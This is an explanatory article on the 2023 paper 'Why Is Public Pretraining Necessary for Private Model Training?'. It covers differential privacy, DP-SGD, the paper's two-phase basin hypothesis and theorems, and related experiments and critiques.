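# "Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?" by Thomas Steinke and coauthors

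## The paper and the observation it sets out to explain

*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) is a machine learning paper by Arun Ganesh, Mahdi Haghifam, Milad Nasr, Sewoong Oh, Thomas Steinke, Om Thakkar, Abhradeep Thakurta and Lun Wang. It is about models that learn from sensitive data, such as medical images, under a mathematical guarantee that the finished model reveals little about any one person. Training under this guarantee usually makes a model much less accurate. By 2022 researchers had found that they could avoid much of this loss through public pretraining, which means first training the model in the ordinary way on data that needs no protection. Public pretraining also helps models trained without the guarantee, but often far less, and the paper proposes a reason for the difference.

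The authors are listed alphabetically, so Steinke's fifth place doesn't show who led the work. Seven of the eight gave Google addresses. The eighth, Haghifam, was at the University of Toronto and did part of the work as an intern at Google Brain. The group posted a preprint in February 2023 and presented the paper that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Honolulu.

### Training under differential privacy

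Trained models leak. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, list attacks that work out whether a given record was in the training data, and others that recover the data itself. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and three coauthors introduced in 2006, counters these attacks by capping the influence of every single record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

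$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Here $M$ is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. Smaller values of epsilon and delta mean stronger privacy. Epsilon sets the main bound, and delta is a small allowance on top of it, which researchers usually set well below one divided by the number of records. Leaving delta aside, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$, about 20 times at $\varepsilon=3$, and nearly 3,000 times at $\varepsilon=8$. Ganesh and colleagues call $\varepsilon=8$ a weak guarantee, which seems fair, though much of the evidence below comes from that setting.

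In this literature, only a differentially private algorithm may use private data, while any algorithm may use public data. The analyst decides which data to treat as public, and in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024) question whether text and images scraped from the web should count as public.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of training examples and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that would increase the model's error fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way, and repeats. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, an operation called clipping.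 It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise. In the notation of Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, the noisy gradient for a batch of $B$ examples and a model with $p$ parameters is

$$\bar g=\frac1B\sum_{i}\mathrm{Clip}(\nabla L_i,\,C)+z,\qquad z\sim N\!\left(0,\;\frac{C^2\sigma^2}{B^2}I_p\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Clip}(v,C)=v\cdot\min(1,\,C/\lVert v\rVert)$. The update is then the usual one, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bar g$, with step size $\eta$. Clipping ensures that no example can contribute more than $C/B$ to the average, and the noise, with standard deviation $\sigma C/B$ in every coordinate, blurs a contribution of that size. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the right $\sigma$ depends on epsilon and delta, on the number of steps, and on the fraction of the data in each batch.

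Large models look like bad candidates for private training because noise is added to every parameter separately. The length of the noise vector is roughly $\sigma C\sqrt p/B$, which grows with the number of parameters $p$, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than $C$, however large the model. The smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 125 million parameters, so $\sqrt p$ is about 11,200. With a batch of 1,024 examples and $\sigma=1$ (a round number for illustration), the noise is about eleven times as long as the longest gradient that clipping permits. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels over many steps, while the gradient tends to keep pointing the same way.

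This cannot be the complete explanation of why private deep learning worked badly, although it was the standard one for years. Li and colleagues took four sizes of GPT-2, all pretrained on public data, and fine-tuned them under the same privacy budget. The larger models did better, even though their noise vectors were longer.

### The gap in the published results

Ganesh and colleagues open with a small table compiled from Li and colleagues' results. The task, E2E, is to turn a restaurant's listed details (name, type of food, price, area and so on) into a sentence or two of English. It has a little over 40,000 training examples. The table reports BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely generated text matches reference texts.

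| | No privacy | $\varepsilon=8$ | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public pretraining | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| Without public pretraining | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |
| Gain from pretraining | 3.73 | 38.94 | |

The "cost of privacy" in the last column is the first column minus the second, in BLEU points. It is not a value of epsilon, although the neighbouring columns have epsilon in their headings. Both private runs have the same epsilon.

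Pretraining therefore adds less than four points without privacy, but nearly 39 with even a weak guarantee. At $\varepsilon=3$ the model trained from scratch drops to 15.46 while the pretrained model still scores 61.52, so the gain rises to 46 points. Both rows use the GPT-2 architecture and update all its parameters, so the $\sqrt p$ argument can't explain the difference between them. They are supposed to differ only in their starting point.

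The hedge matters because private training is very sensitive to its settings. Li and colleagues list the batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths they searched for each fine-tuning method, but give no such list for the runs from scratch. A better-tuned run might have scored above 24.25, but closing the gap would have required an enormous improvement.

A second reservation is that pretraining may add only 3.73 points in the first column because a model that reaches 65.73 from scratch has little left to gain on E2E. DART, a harder task of the same kind with entries on many subjects from Wikipedia, gives some idea of how much this matters. There the non-private model scores 26.79 from scratch and 42.78 with pretraining, a gain of 16 points. At $\varepsilon=8$ the scores are 7.77 and 35.06, a gain of 27. So pretraining helps ordinary training a good deal when there is room to improve,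 and the ratio of the private gain to the non-private gain falls from ten to one on E2E to less than two to one on DART. The DART ratio probably understates the contrast, since a private model that scores 7.77 is already near the bottom of the scale. Private training lowers the pretrained model's DART score by about 8 points and the from-scratch model's by 19.

The image results in the paper's survey come from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* by De, Berrada and colleagues (2022). Their private task was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and their public data was ImageNet, a much larger set of labelled photographs. At $\varepsilon=8$, test accuracy was 81.4 percent from scratch and 96.7 percent with pretraining. At $\varepsilon=1$, it was 56.8 and 94.7 percent. The gain from pretraining thus grows from 15.3 points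 to 37.9 as privacy tightens, because accuracy falls by 24.6 points without pretraining and only 2.0 with it. The survey table has no column for training without privacy, but De and colleagues mention that one of the networks they used exceeds 95 percent on CIFAR-10 when trained non-privately from scratch, so pretraining could add less than five points in that case.

The survey gives the wrong ImageNet figure for pretraining. It lists 81.8 percent at $\varepsilon=8$, against 32.4 percent without pretraining, for a gain of 49.4 points. The 81.8 percent is the CIFAR-100 result. De and colleagues report 86.7 percent on ImageNet at that epsilon, and 83.8 percent at the much stricter $\varepsilon=0.5$. The correct gain is 54.3 points, so the mistake weakens the paper's own case. The pretraining data was an internal collection of 4 billion labelled images. The run from scratch had a single random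 seed and only a very limited search over settings, because of the computation required.

All these figures date from 2021 and 2022, when private training from scratch was still improving. De and colleagues raised the best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data from 71.7 to 81.4 percent, mostly through larger batches and other changes to the training recipe. At $\varepsilon=1$, an older method that trained a simple classifier on hand-designed image features still beat their networks, with 60.3 percent accuracy. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how well people knew how to train privately from scratch at the time.

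The benchmarks also overstate the benefit of pretraining somewhat. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist mainly of photographs of everyday objects, and Mokhtari and colleagues doubt that success on them carries over to medical images, which public collections may represent poorly. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) partly supports this doubt with results on five collections of chest X-rays. With epsilon at most 1, models with a random start score between 50 and 54, those pretrained on ImageNet between 59 and 75, and those pretrained on other chest X-rays between 74 and 91. Pretraining on similar data helps most, but pretraining on everyday photographs still beats a random start. With the looser privacy of epsilon 9, models with a random start still score between 50 and 57.

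### Why transfer learning seems not to be enough

The standard justification for pretraining is transfer learning, which has nothing to do with privacy. A network trained on a lot of English text or many photographs learns features that are useful for other tasks. This accounts for some gain in every row of the tables above, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gain is so much larger when noise is added to training. E2E is the clearest example. A non-private model trained only on the task's own examples scores 65.73, so those examples contain nearly everything the model needs. A private model trained on the same examples scores 24.25, and a lack of information in the training data doesn't explain the difference.

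This argument is suggestive, but the 39 points could still reflect ordinary transfer learning. Privacy noise acts somewhat like a shortage of data, and transfer learning tends to help most when data are scarce, so the private model could benefit more because it has, in effect, far fewer examples to learn from. The survey tables cannot exclude this explanation because they compare only end results, not the training that produced them. The authors' confidence grew between versions. In the preprint's abstract, the contrast suggests that "there may be a deeper, distinct cause"; in the conference version, it suggests that the gain is "rooted in a fundamentally different cause".

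### The two-phase hypothesis

Ganesh and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the loss. The loss can be pictured as a surface above the space of all parameter settings, where the height at each point is the model's error with those settings. If the surface were convex, like a single bowl, descent from any point would end at the same lowest level. A neural network's loss is not convex, and Ganesh and colleagues sketch it as a surface with many separate bowl-shaped hollows, some deeper than others, which they call basins. Training starts at a random point near the origin, on the high ground between the basins.

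From there, they suggest, training goes through two phases, first getting into a good basin and then settling at its bottom. In the sketch, the surface at the origin slopes gently towards the deepest basin. Ordinary gradient descent can follow this slope, but DP-SGD adds a random push at each step that can outweigh it, so the run may slide into a worse basin and settle there instead. The private dataset would have to be much larger to overcome the noise.

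Once training is inside a basin, the remaining problem is effectively convex and much easier. Noise still affects exactly where training ends up, but the slope on every side leads back to the same low point. Private data are sufficient for this second phase. Public data are often worse for it, because there are too few of them or because they come from a different distribution, which puts their lowest point in not quite the right place. It therefore makes sense to use public data to select the basin and private data to finish the descent, as public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning does.

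The idea that choosing is the hard part under privacy has a precedent in theory. Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2017 that any differentially private method with constant error needs on the order of $\sqrt k\,\log d$ flips of each coin to pick the $k$ coins most likely to land heads from a set of $d$. Without privacy, on the order of $\log d$ flips of each coin suffice for any $k$. Ganesh, Thakurta and Jalaj Upadhyay later turned this selection problem into an optimisation problem by designing a loss with one basin per coin, so that finding the best basin means finding the best coin.

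The hypothesis is about the losses that people meet in practice. The paper argues for it partly by proving separation results on artificial problems, where the loss can be designed to have whatever shape is needed, and partly through experiments on an image classifier and a speech recogniser.

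## What the theorems prove about combining public and private data

The theorems grew out of a bound on coin selection that Steinke and Ullman proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* (2017). Picking the best $k$ of $d$ coins takes about $\sqrt k\,\log d$ flips of each coin with privacy, compared with about $\log d$ without it. Each of $n$ people supplies one flip of every coin. The coins might represent genetic traits, some of them unusually common among patients. The bound holds at $\varepsilon=1$ even when the algorithm is allowed to pick coins that fall short of the best ones by 0.1 on average.

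The proof measures how much the algorithm's choice of coins depends on individual people's data. It adds up, over all $n$ people, how far each person's flips of the chosen coins exceed those coins' true chances of heads. Privacy limits each person's share of this sum to order $\sqrt k$, because swapping that person's record for a stranger's would barely change the choice. Accuracy forces the sum up to order $k\log d$, because the coins with the most heads in a sample have usually exceeded their true chances. Both can hold only if $n\sqrt k$ is at least of order $k\log d$, and dividing by $\sqrt k$ gives the bound on $n$.

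For $k=1$, private and non-private selection both need about $\log d$ people, so at this level of privacy and accuracy, privacy doesn't change the order of magnitude needed to pick the single best coin. Privacy requires many more people when the algorithm must get many things right at once. For example, picking 100 coins takes about ten times as many people as it would without privacy. This pattern, which the theorems share, fits poorly with the two-phase hypothesis, in which the hard step is choosing one good basin.

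### A loss with two blocks

Ganesh and colleagues don't use coins in their proof. They use mean estimation, where the data are points within distance 1 of the origin in $d$ dimensions and the task is to estimate the population average. The loss for a guess $\theta$ and a data point $x$ is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-x\rVert^2$, so the excess loss is half the squared distance from the guess to the true mean. On the hardest distributions, and ignoring constants, no algorithm can get below

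$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2}+\frac1n}_{\text{with privacy}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac1n}_{\text{without privacy}} .$$

The $1/n$ term is sampling error, which doesn't depend on the dimension because every point lies within the same distance of the origin. The additional term in the private rate comes from noise. One record can move the average of $n$ points by about $1/n$, so a private algorithm has to add noise of about $1/(\varepsilon n)$ to each coordinate, and the squared noise adds up over $d$ coordinates. DP-SGD achieves the private rate up to logarithmic factors.

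The construction joins two of these problems, one that is too hard for the private data and one that is too hard for the public data. An integer $p$ sets all the sizes (it is not the parameter count, for which the previous section used the same letter). The model has a wide block $\theta_1$ with $p^4$ coordinates and a heavy block $\theta_2$ with only $p$ coordinates, whose loss counts $p$ times over. Each data point has a matching pair of parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the total loss is

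$$\ell=\ell_1(\theta_1;x_1)+p\,q(\theta_1)\,\ell_2(\theta_2;x_2).$$

Both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are squared distances, with caps that matter only far from the data. The factor $q$ controls how much $\ell_2$ contributes to the loss. It is 0 at the origin, where training starts, so a gradient step from there changes only the wide block. It rises linearly to 1 as $\theta_1$ approaches a region $S$ around the wide block's solution, and inside $S$ the heavy block counts in full. Ganesh and colleagues shift $\ell_2$ so that it is never positive, so increasing $q$ never raises the loss.

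Theorem 2.1 concerns $p$ public samples and $p^2$ private samples from the same distribution, with $\varepsilon=1$. For any algorithm that uses only the public samples and any private algorithm that uses only the private samples, there is a distribution on which both have excess loss of at least a constant that does not depend on $p$. Gradient descent on the public samples followed by DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the excess loss to about $1/p$, up to logarithmic factors, on every distribution in the family.

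The lower bounds follow from the two rates. An algorithm that did well on the whole loss would also do well on either block alone, because one could add invented values for the other block to the data and run the algorithm on the result. The rate is $p^4/(p^2)^2=1$ for private data on the wide block and $1/p$ for public data on the heavy block. Multiplying the second rate by the heavy block's weight $p$ also gives 1.

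For the upper bound, one gradient step on the public data moves $\theta_1$ from the origin to the average of the public points. This average has error $1/p$ and almost certainly lies inside $S$. DP-SGD then solves the heavy block, which has few enough coordinates that $p^2$ private samples suffice. But DP-SGD also adds noise to the $p^4$ coordinates of the wide block, which the public data have just set. Ganesh and colleagues limit this noise by shrinking the heavy block's data into a ball with a radius of order $p^{-5/2}$ at most. The private phase then needs only tiny steps, and its noise moves the wide block by at most about $1/p$ in total.

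With $p=10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the wide block has 10,000 coordinates and the heavy block has 10. There are 10 public samples and 100 private ones.

| Data used | Error on wide block | Error on heavy block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private samples | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 10 public samples | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 public, then 100 private | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

An error of about 1 on the wide block is no better than ignoring the data, since all the points lie within distance 1 of the origin. Treating all 110 samples as private only lowers the total error to about 0.93.

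The private row assumes that the switch is on, which a private algorithm can easily arrange. In the family of hard distributions, the true mean of the wide block always lies at nearly the same distance from the origin, and $S$ is the shell of points at about that distance. The algorithm can therefore compute where the shell is without looking at the data and start training there. Private training will still fail on the wide block because it can't find the right point on the shell. The paper's illustration has one coordinate per block, so the shell appears as two separate wells and the problem looks like a choice between basins. In higher dimensions, the shell is a single connected hollow sphere. Ganesh and colleagues mention that the construction would also work with many disconnected basins, but the proof doesn't need them.

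The switch therefore serves only to keep the public gradient step from disturbing the heavy block, and plays no part in making private training fail. An algorithm designed for the structure of the loss could use the two datasets in either order, averaging the public data for the wide block and privately averaging the private data for the heavy one. At these sample sizes, the theorem proves that both kinds of data are needed, but not that the public data must come first.

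### Public data from a different distribution

In practice, public data are usually plentiful but differ somewhat from the private data. Theorem 2.2 covers this case by changing the construction slightly so that the heavy block's part of every public sample is zero. Public data then contain no information about the heavy block, so no amount of public data alone is enough. The rest of the proof is almost unchanged because the public gradient step never used that part of the data.

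On the wide block, however, where the private data are too few, the public and private distributions are still identical. The public data are useless only where the private data suffice. Real public data are unlikely to split so neatly. The argument still works with some mismatch, since an offset of length $\tau$ between the public and private means on the wide block adds about $\tau^2/2$ to the error. With $p=10$, an offset of 0.45 would double the wide block's error from 0.1 to 0.2. Much larger offsets would ruin the result, because there aren't enough private data to correct them.

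Setlur, Thaker and Ullman (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove a general version of this limit for estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. If the public mean may be further from the private mean than the target error, public data bring no benefit and the private data must be sufficient alone. They also rule out an intermediate distance at which a large amount of slightly wrong public data could usefully combine with a few private samples. When the shift is small, either the public data must already be sufficient alone or the total amount of data must be enough to solve the problem privately. The same holds for linear regression.

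Pretraining a small neural network could be harmful if the public and private data match poorly. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that classifies inputs made of two patches, one containing a feature of the class and the other only noise. Xu and Chen assume that public pretraining has aligned the network with the public features, rotate those features by an angle to produce the private data, and fine-tune with DP-SGD. Their upper bound on the final loss has one part for sampling error, one for privacy noise, and one proportional to the loss at the start of fine-tuning. This starting loss grows with the angle, and once it exceeds the loss of a randomly initialised network, pretraining can leave the model worse off than training from scratch.

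This is an upper bound, so it allows for harm but doesn't prove that harm occurs. The influence of the starting point also fades exponentially with the number of training steps, but every extra step requires more noise for the same epsilon, so a private run can't simply continue for longer. Xu and Chen also pretrained networks on upright images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones at $\varepsilon=3$. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 91 percent with no rotation to 66 percent at 22.5 degrees and 37 percent at 67.5 degrees. A smaller network fell from 70 to 49 percent. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99 to 94 percent. These results fit the theory, but showing harm would require a comparison with private training from scratch on the same rotated images.

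*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) gives a more hopeful result. It studies a linear model in which the public and private tasks can have very different answers but depend on the same few directions in the data. Public data reveal those directions, so private data are needed only to find the answer within them, which takes far fewer samples. This suggests that public data can differ greatly from the private distribution and still help, if the two share the structure that would otherwise take many private samples to learn. The model's relevance to neural networks depends on how well a shared set of directions describes what pretrained networks learn.

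### How much private data would be enough

The word "necessary" in the paper's title is stronger than what the theorems prove. Ganesh and colleagues point out that in the setting of Theorem 2.1, either $p^2$ public samples or $p^5$ private samples would be enough alone, and they warn against reading the theorem as proof that both kinds of data are strictly necessary. They prefer to read it as showing that a little public data greatly reduces the private data needed. They are less careful in their closing discussion, where they refer to "natural learning tasks where public data is necessary and sufficient".

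The figure of $p^5$ samples is also far higher than necessary. By the paper's own rate, the private error on the wide block is about $p^4/n^2$ at $\varepsilon=1$, so reducing it to $1/p$ takes $n=p^{2.5}$ samples. The heavy block needs only $p^2$, so $p^{2.5}$ samples are enough for the whole problem, up to logarithmic factors. For $p=10$, that is about 316 samples instead of 100,000.

This makes the separation smaller. In the worked example, about 250 private samples would match the total error of 0.21, so the 10 public samples save about 150 private ones. In general, the public data reduce the private requirement from $p^{2.5}$ to $p^2$, a factor of $\sqrt p$, whereas the paper's figure would imply a factor of $p^3$. The factor isn't fundamental, though. Making the wide block wider would raise the private requirement without limit but leave the public requirement unchanged, because non-private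 error doesn't depend on dimension.

Some problems cannot be solved privately without public data. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (Ullah, Menart and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of thresholds, rules that label a number positive if it lies above some cut-off. Thresholds are among the easiest things to learn without privacy. But when the numbers can take infinitely many values, no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds in general, however much data it has. A small set of public examples, even unlabeled, makes it possible. Theorem 2.1 involves no such impossibility.

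### Convex losses and worst-case limits

The two-phase hypothesis depends on the loss having many basins. In an appendix, however, Ganesh and colleagues prove the same separation for a loss with only one. Theorem D.1 drops the switch and uses

$$\ell=\tfrac12\lVert\theta_1-x_1\rVert^2+\frac{p}{2r^2}\lVert\theta_2-x_2\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the radius of the heavy block's tiny ball. This is a convex quadratic, a single bowl that is much steeper in some directions than in others. The sample sizes and the errors are the same as before. The one new condition is that the parameters must stay within a bounded set, since the public gradient step now moves the heavy block as well and would otherwise throw it a long way off.

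Ganesh and colleagues call this result surprising. It means the theorems don't show that non-convexity is the cause of the trouble. With only one basin, private training can't choose the wrong one, but it still fails because it has to estimate $p^4$ coordinates from $p^2$ samples. The theorems are consistent with the two-phase hypothesis, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that public data help because they can be used in high dimensions without adding noise for privacy.

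The convex version also seems to clash with a negative result. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, compare all possible ways of combining the two kinds of data with two simple baselines: throw away the private data, or treat the public data as private and run the best private algorithm on everything. With $n$ samples in total, of which $n_{\text{pub}}$ are public, the best achievable worst-case errors are, up to logarithms,

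$$\min\Big\{\frac1{n_{\text{pub}}},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2}+\frac1n\Big\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt{n_{\text{pub}}}},\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big\}$$

for mean estimation and for convex losses respectively. Each term in the braces is the error of one baseline, so nothing cleverer can beat the better baseline by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

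Constant-factor improvements can still be useful. Lowy and colleagues designed an estimator that weights public and private samples differently, and in one example with 10,000 samples, 80 of them public, it nearly halves the error of both baselines. Their lower bound assumes that the algorithm treats all coordinates alike. Ullah and colleagues prove the bound without this assumption and extend it to strongly convex losses, which include the quadratic in Theorem D.1.

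Yet in the worked example the combination has an error of 0.21 while both baselines have errors near 1, and the gap widens as $p$ grows. This is consistent with the worst-case bound, which is determined by the hardest problems in a class. Lowy and colleagues prove that for any given sample sizes, dimension and maximum steepness, the class contains some problem on which no algorithm does much better than the baselines, but other problems in the class can be much easier.

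The same formula shows how different the hardest problem is from the one in Theorem D.1. With $p=10$ and the heavy block rescaled to unit size, the steepest slope of the loss is about 10. Multiplying the convex rate by this slope gives a worst-case error of roughly $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. To be that hard, a problem has to be steep in a great many directions at once. The quadratic in Theorem D.1 is steep in only ten of its 10,010 directions, and 100 private samples are enough for those. The other 10,000 directions are shallow, so a rough estimate from 10 public samples is enough. In plain mean estimation every direction counts equally, so the directions can't be split between public and private data in this way.

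Lowy and colleagues leave open what distinguishes the problems where public data help by more than a constant factor. Setlur and colleagues observe that the positive results typically use public data to reduce the dimension or to pretrain, when doing so privately would be much harder. One of Ullah and colleagues' algorithms reduces the dimension in this way. It uses unlabelled public data to find a small subspace that captures what matters about the private data, then privately trains a linear model in that subspace, so the error no longer depends on the original dimension.

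## Experiments on whether early training decides the result

If the two-phase hypothesis is right, privacy noise should do more damage early in training than late. If the loss has a single basin, there is reason to expect the opposite, because later steps gradually erase the errors from early noise, while errors from the last few steps remain. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier research on convex losses which found that private training does benefit more from less noise towards the end. Measuring when noise does the most damage can therefore help distinguish the two-phase hypothesis from simpler explanations, which the theorems could not do.

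### Public training before or after private training

In their first experiment, Ganesh and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. Each run had 60 epochs of DP-SGD (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and a fixed number of epochs of ordinary training on public data. They varied how many of the public epochs came before the private training rather than after it.

One version used 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 itself as public data and allowed 200 public epochs. The other used 20,000 images from a related dataset, CINIC-10, and allowed 30. In both, test accuracy was highest when all the public epochs came first. With the 2,000 images, most of the gain came within the first 100 epochs. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached a good basin by then, though it may instead have learned all it could from so few images.

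The paper reports a private set of 58,000 images. That can't be right if the test images were kept out of training, because 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images form the test set. The correct number is presumably 48,000.

The choice of CINIC-10 is a larger problem, because Ganesh and colleagues present it as out-of-distribution data. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) explain in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* that the dataset consists of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 210,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet. The public data came from its training part, where 20,000 of the 90,000 images are from CIFAR-10. A random draw of 20,000 would include about 4,400 CIFAR-10 images, more than twice as many as in the in-distribution version. Ganesh and colleagues don't mention removing them. If they left them in, the model trained without noise on images that were supposed to be private.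 The test scores are still valid, because Darlow and colleagues put every CIFAR-10 test image into CINIC-10's test part. The comparison of orders is also still valid, since every run used the same public images, but it is weak evidence about public data from a different source.

The design also has a confound, because moving the public epochs changes the order of the data as well as the timing of the noise. A run that ends with 200 passes through the same 2,000 public images may overfit to them and lose some of what it learned from the much larger private set. Public data could then work best at the start even if noise were equally harmful at every stage.

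### Less noise in the first or the last epoch

The second experiment avoids this confound because it uses no public data. Ganesh and colleagues trained privately on CIFAR-10, adding less noise in either the first or the last epoch while keeping the total epsilon the same. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Less noise in first epoch | Less noise in last epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
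| $\varepsilon=1$ | 46.7 ± 0.3 | 46.3 ± 0.3 | 0.4 |
| $\varepsilon=3$ | 49.6 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 0.5 | 1.6 |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | 54.0 ± 0.8 | 52.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 |

The difference at $\varepsilon=1$ is within the margin of error. If the margins are standard errors, which the paper doesn't specify, the other two differences are about 2 and 1.7 times their standard errors. These two differences are modest evidence for the hypothesis and against the convex pattern.

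The effect is tiny compared with the 15 to 38 points that pretraining adds on the same dataset. Changing one epoch is a small intervention, so a tiny effect doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis. It counts more against it that the difference is smallest at $\varepsilon=1$, where the noise is strongest and should be most likely to push a run into the wrong basin. The table also has no run with equal noise in every epoch, so it can't show whether either schedule improves on the usual one.

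### Basins in a speech recogniser

In the third experiment, Ganesh and colleagues tried to locate the basins. They trained ConformerM, a speech recognition network, on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. Both private models have $\varepsilon=9.8$.

| Model | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 100,000 steps on all the data | None |
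| Private from scratch | None | 20,000 steps on 90 percent |
| Pretrained, then private | 10,000 steps on 10 percent | 1,000 steps on the other 90 percent |

Ganesh and colleagues used 128 test recordings to compute the loss across the plane in parameter space that contains three models: a non-private model, a pretrained private model, and a model trained privately from scratch. The pretrained private model was in the same basin as the non-private one, at a distance of 671. The model trained from scratch was 1,738 away, on the far side of a ridge of higher loss. They conclude that public pretraining helps by leading the model to a good basin.

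The distances are weak evidence for this. The model trained from scratch took 20 times as many noisy steps, and noise moves a model away from where it would otherwise have ended up, regardless of the shape of the basins. Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, found that image classifiers trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=1$ ended up 142 units from the origin, compared with 86 for ordinary training.

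A ridge between two models also doesn't prove that one is in a worse basin. Watson and colleagues trained the same network several times without privacy, from different random starting points. The models reached equally low losses, but the loss was much higher along the straight line between them. One reason is that swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes its position in parameter space but not its behaviour. The line between the original and swapped networks can pass through much worse ones. So a second non-private speech model trained from a new random start might also have been separated from the first by a ridge. Ganesh and colleagues didn't train such a model, and they don't say whether their three models shared a starting point.

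To show that the private model was stuck in a worse basin, Steinke and coauthors could have continued its training without noise and checked whether its loss stayed high.

### Swapping the early and late phases

Watson and colleagues ran essentially that test on CIFAR-10. They divided 30 epochs of training into two phases and used either ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or DP-SGD in each, giving four combinations. The second phase began after 15 epochs for LeNet, a network of about 50,000 parameters, and after 3 epochs for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. With DP-SGD in both phases, the noise level gave $\varepsilon\approx7$.

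The late phase of training determined the final loss. Models that finished with SGD reached similarly low losses whether they had started with SGD or DP-SGD. Models that finished with DP-SGD ended with higher losses. Those that had started with SGD got worse after the switch, until their losses were about as high as those of models trained with DP-SGD throughout. The pattern held when Watson and colleagues varied the length of the early phase.

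The recovery after a private start is evidence against the strictest version of the two-phase hypothesis, in which early noise permanently traps a model in a bad basin. This evidence isn't decisive, because SGD ran for 15 or 27 epochs on the full training set, which may be enough to recover from almost any start. The decline after an SGD start is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. As in public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning, the non-private phase comes first, and here the data in the two phases match perfectly, so the hypothesis predicts that the benefit of the good start should last.

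However, the late phase can't always be the only one that matters. The GPT-2 models that scored 63 and 24 on E2E both finished with private training at the same epsilon and differed only in how they started. GPT-2's pretraining was far longer than 3 or 15 epochs on CIFAR-10. Watson and colleagues found that DP-SGD usually left the basin SGD had found, but was more likely to stay in it after a longer early phase and with a larger epsilon. The speech model that stayed in its basin had 10,000 steps of pretraining and only 1,000 private steps.

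The two groups also measured different things. Ganesh and colleagues moved a small amount of public or low-noise training between the start and end of the run, which shows where a limited amount of it helps most. Watson and colleagues removed the noise and clipping from a whole phase, which shows whether one phase can undo the effect of the other. Both results can be true, since reducing noise may help slightly more in the first epoch than in the last, even though many noisy epochs at the end can undo the benefit of a good start.

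### Slow progress instead of a wrong basin

Like the convex Theorem D.1, *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit of pretraining without relying on a choice between basins. It argues that noise makes each training step less effective, most of all where the loss surface is sharply curved.

They approximate the loss around the current model by a quadratic and work out how much one noisy step should lower it on average. With the best possible step size, the improvement per training example is

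$$\frac{\Delta L}{B}=\frac12\cdot\frac{\lVert G\rVert^4}{B\,G^\top HG+\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\dfrac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{B\,c^2}} .$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $G$ is the true gradient, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $c$ is the average factor by which clipping shrinks a gradient.

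Only the last term in the denominator comes from privacy. Privacy noise pushes the model in all directions at once, so this term depends on the trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, which adds up the curvature over every direction in parameter space. The first term depends only on the curvature along the gradient.

Bu and colleagues illustrate the formula with round numbers, setting $\mathrm{tr}(H)/c^2$ to 200 million in pretraining and 2 million in fine-tuning. With a batch of 100, the first two terms total 30,000 in both cases, but the privacy term is 500,000 in pretraining and only 5,000 in fine-tuning. So in pretraining, each example contributes about 6 percent as much progress as it would without noise, compared with about 86 percent in fine-tuning. Larger batches shrink the privacy term but increase the first term. With these numbers, the best batch size for private pretraining is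 about 700, and each example still contributes less than a fifth as much as in a non-private run with a batch of 100.

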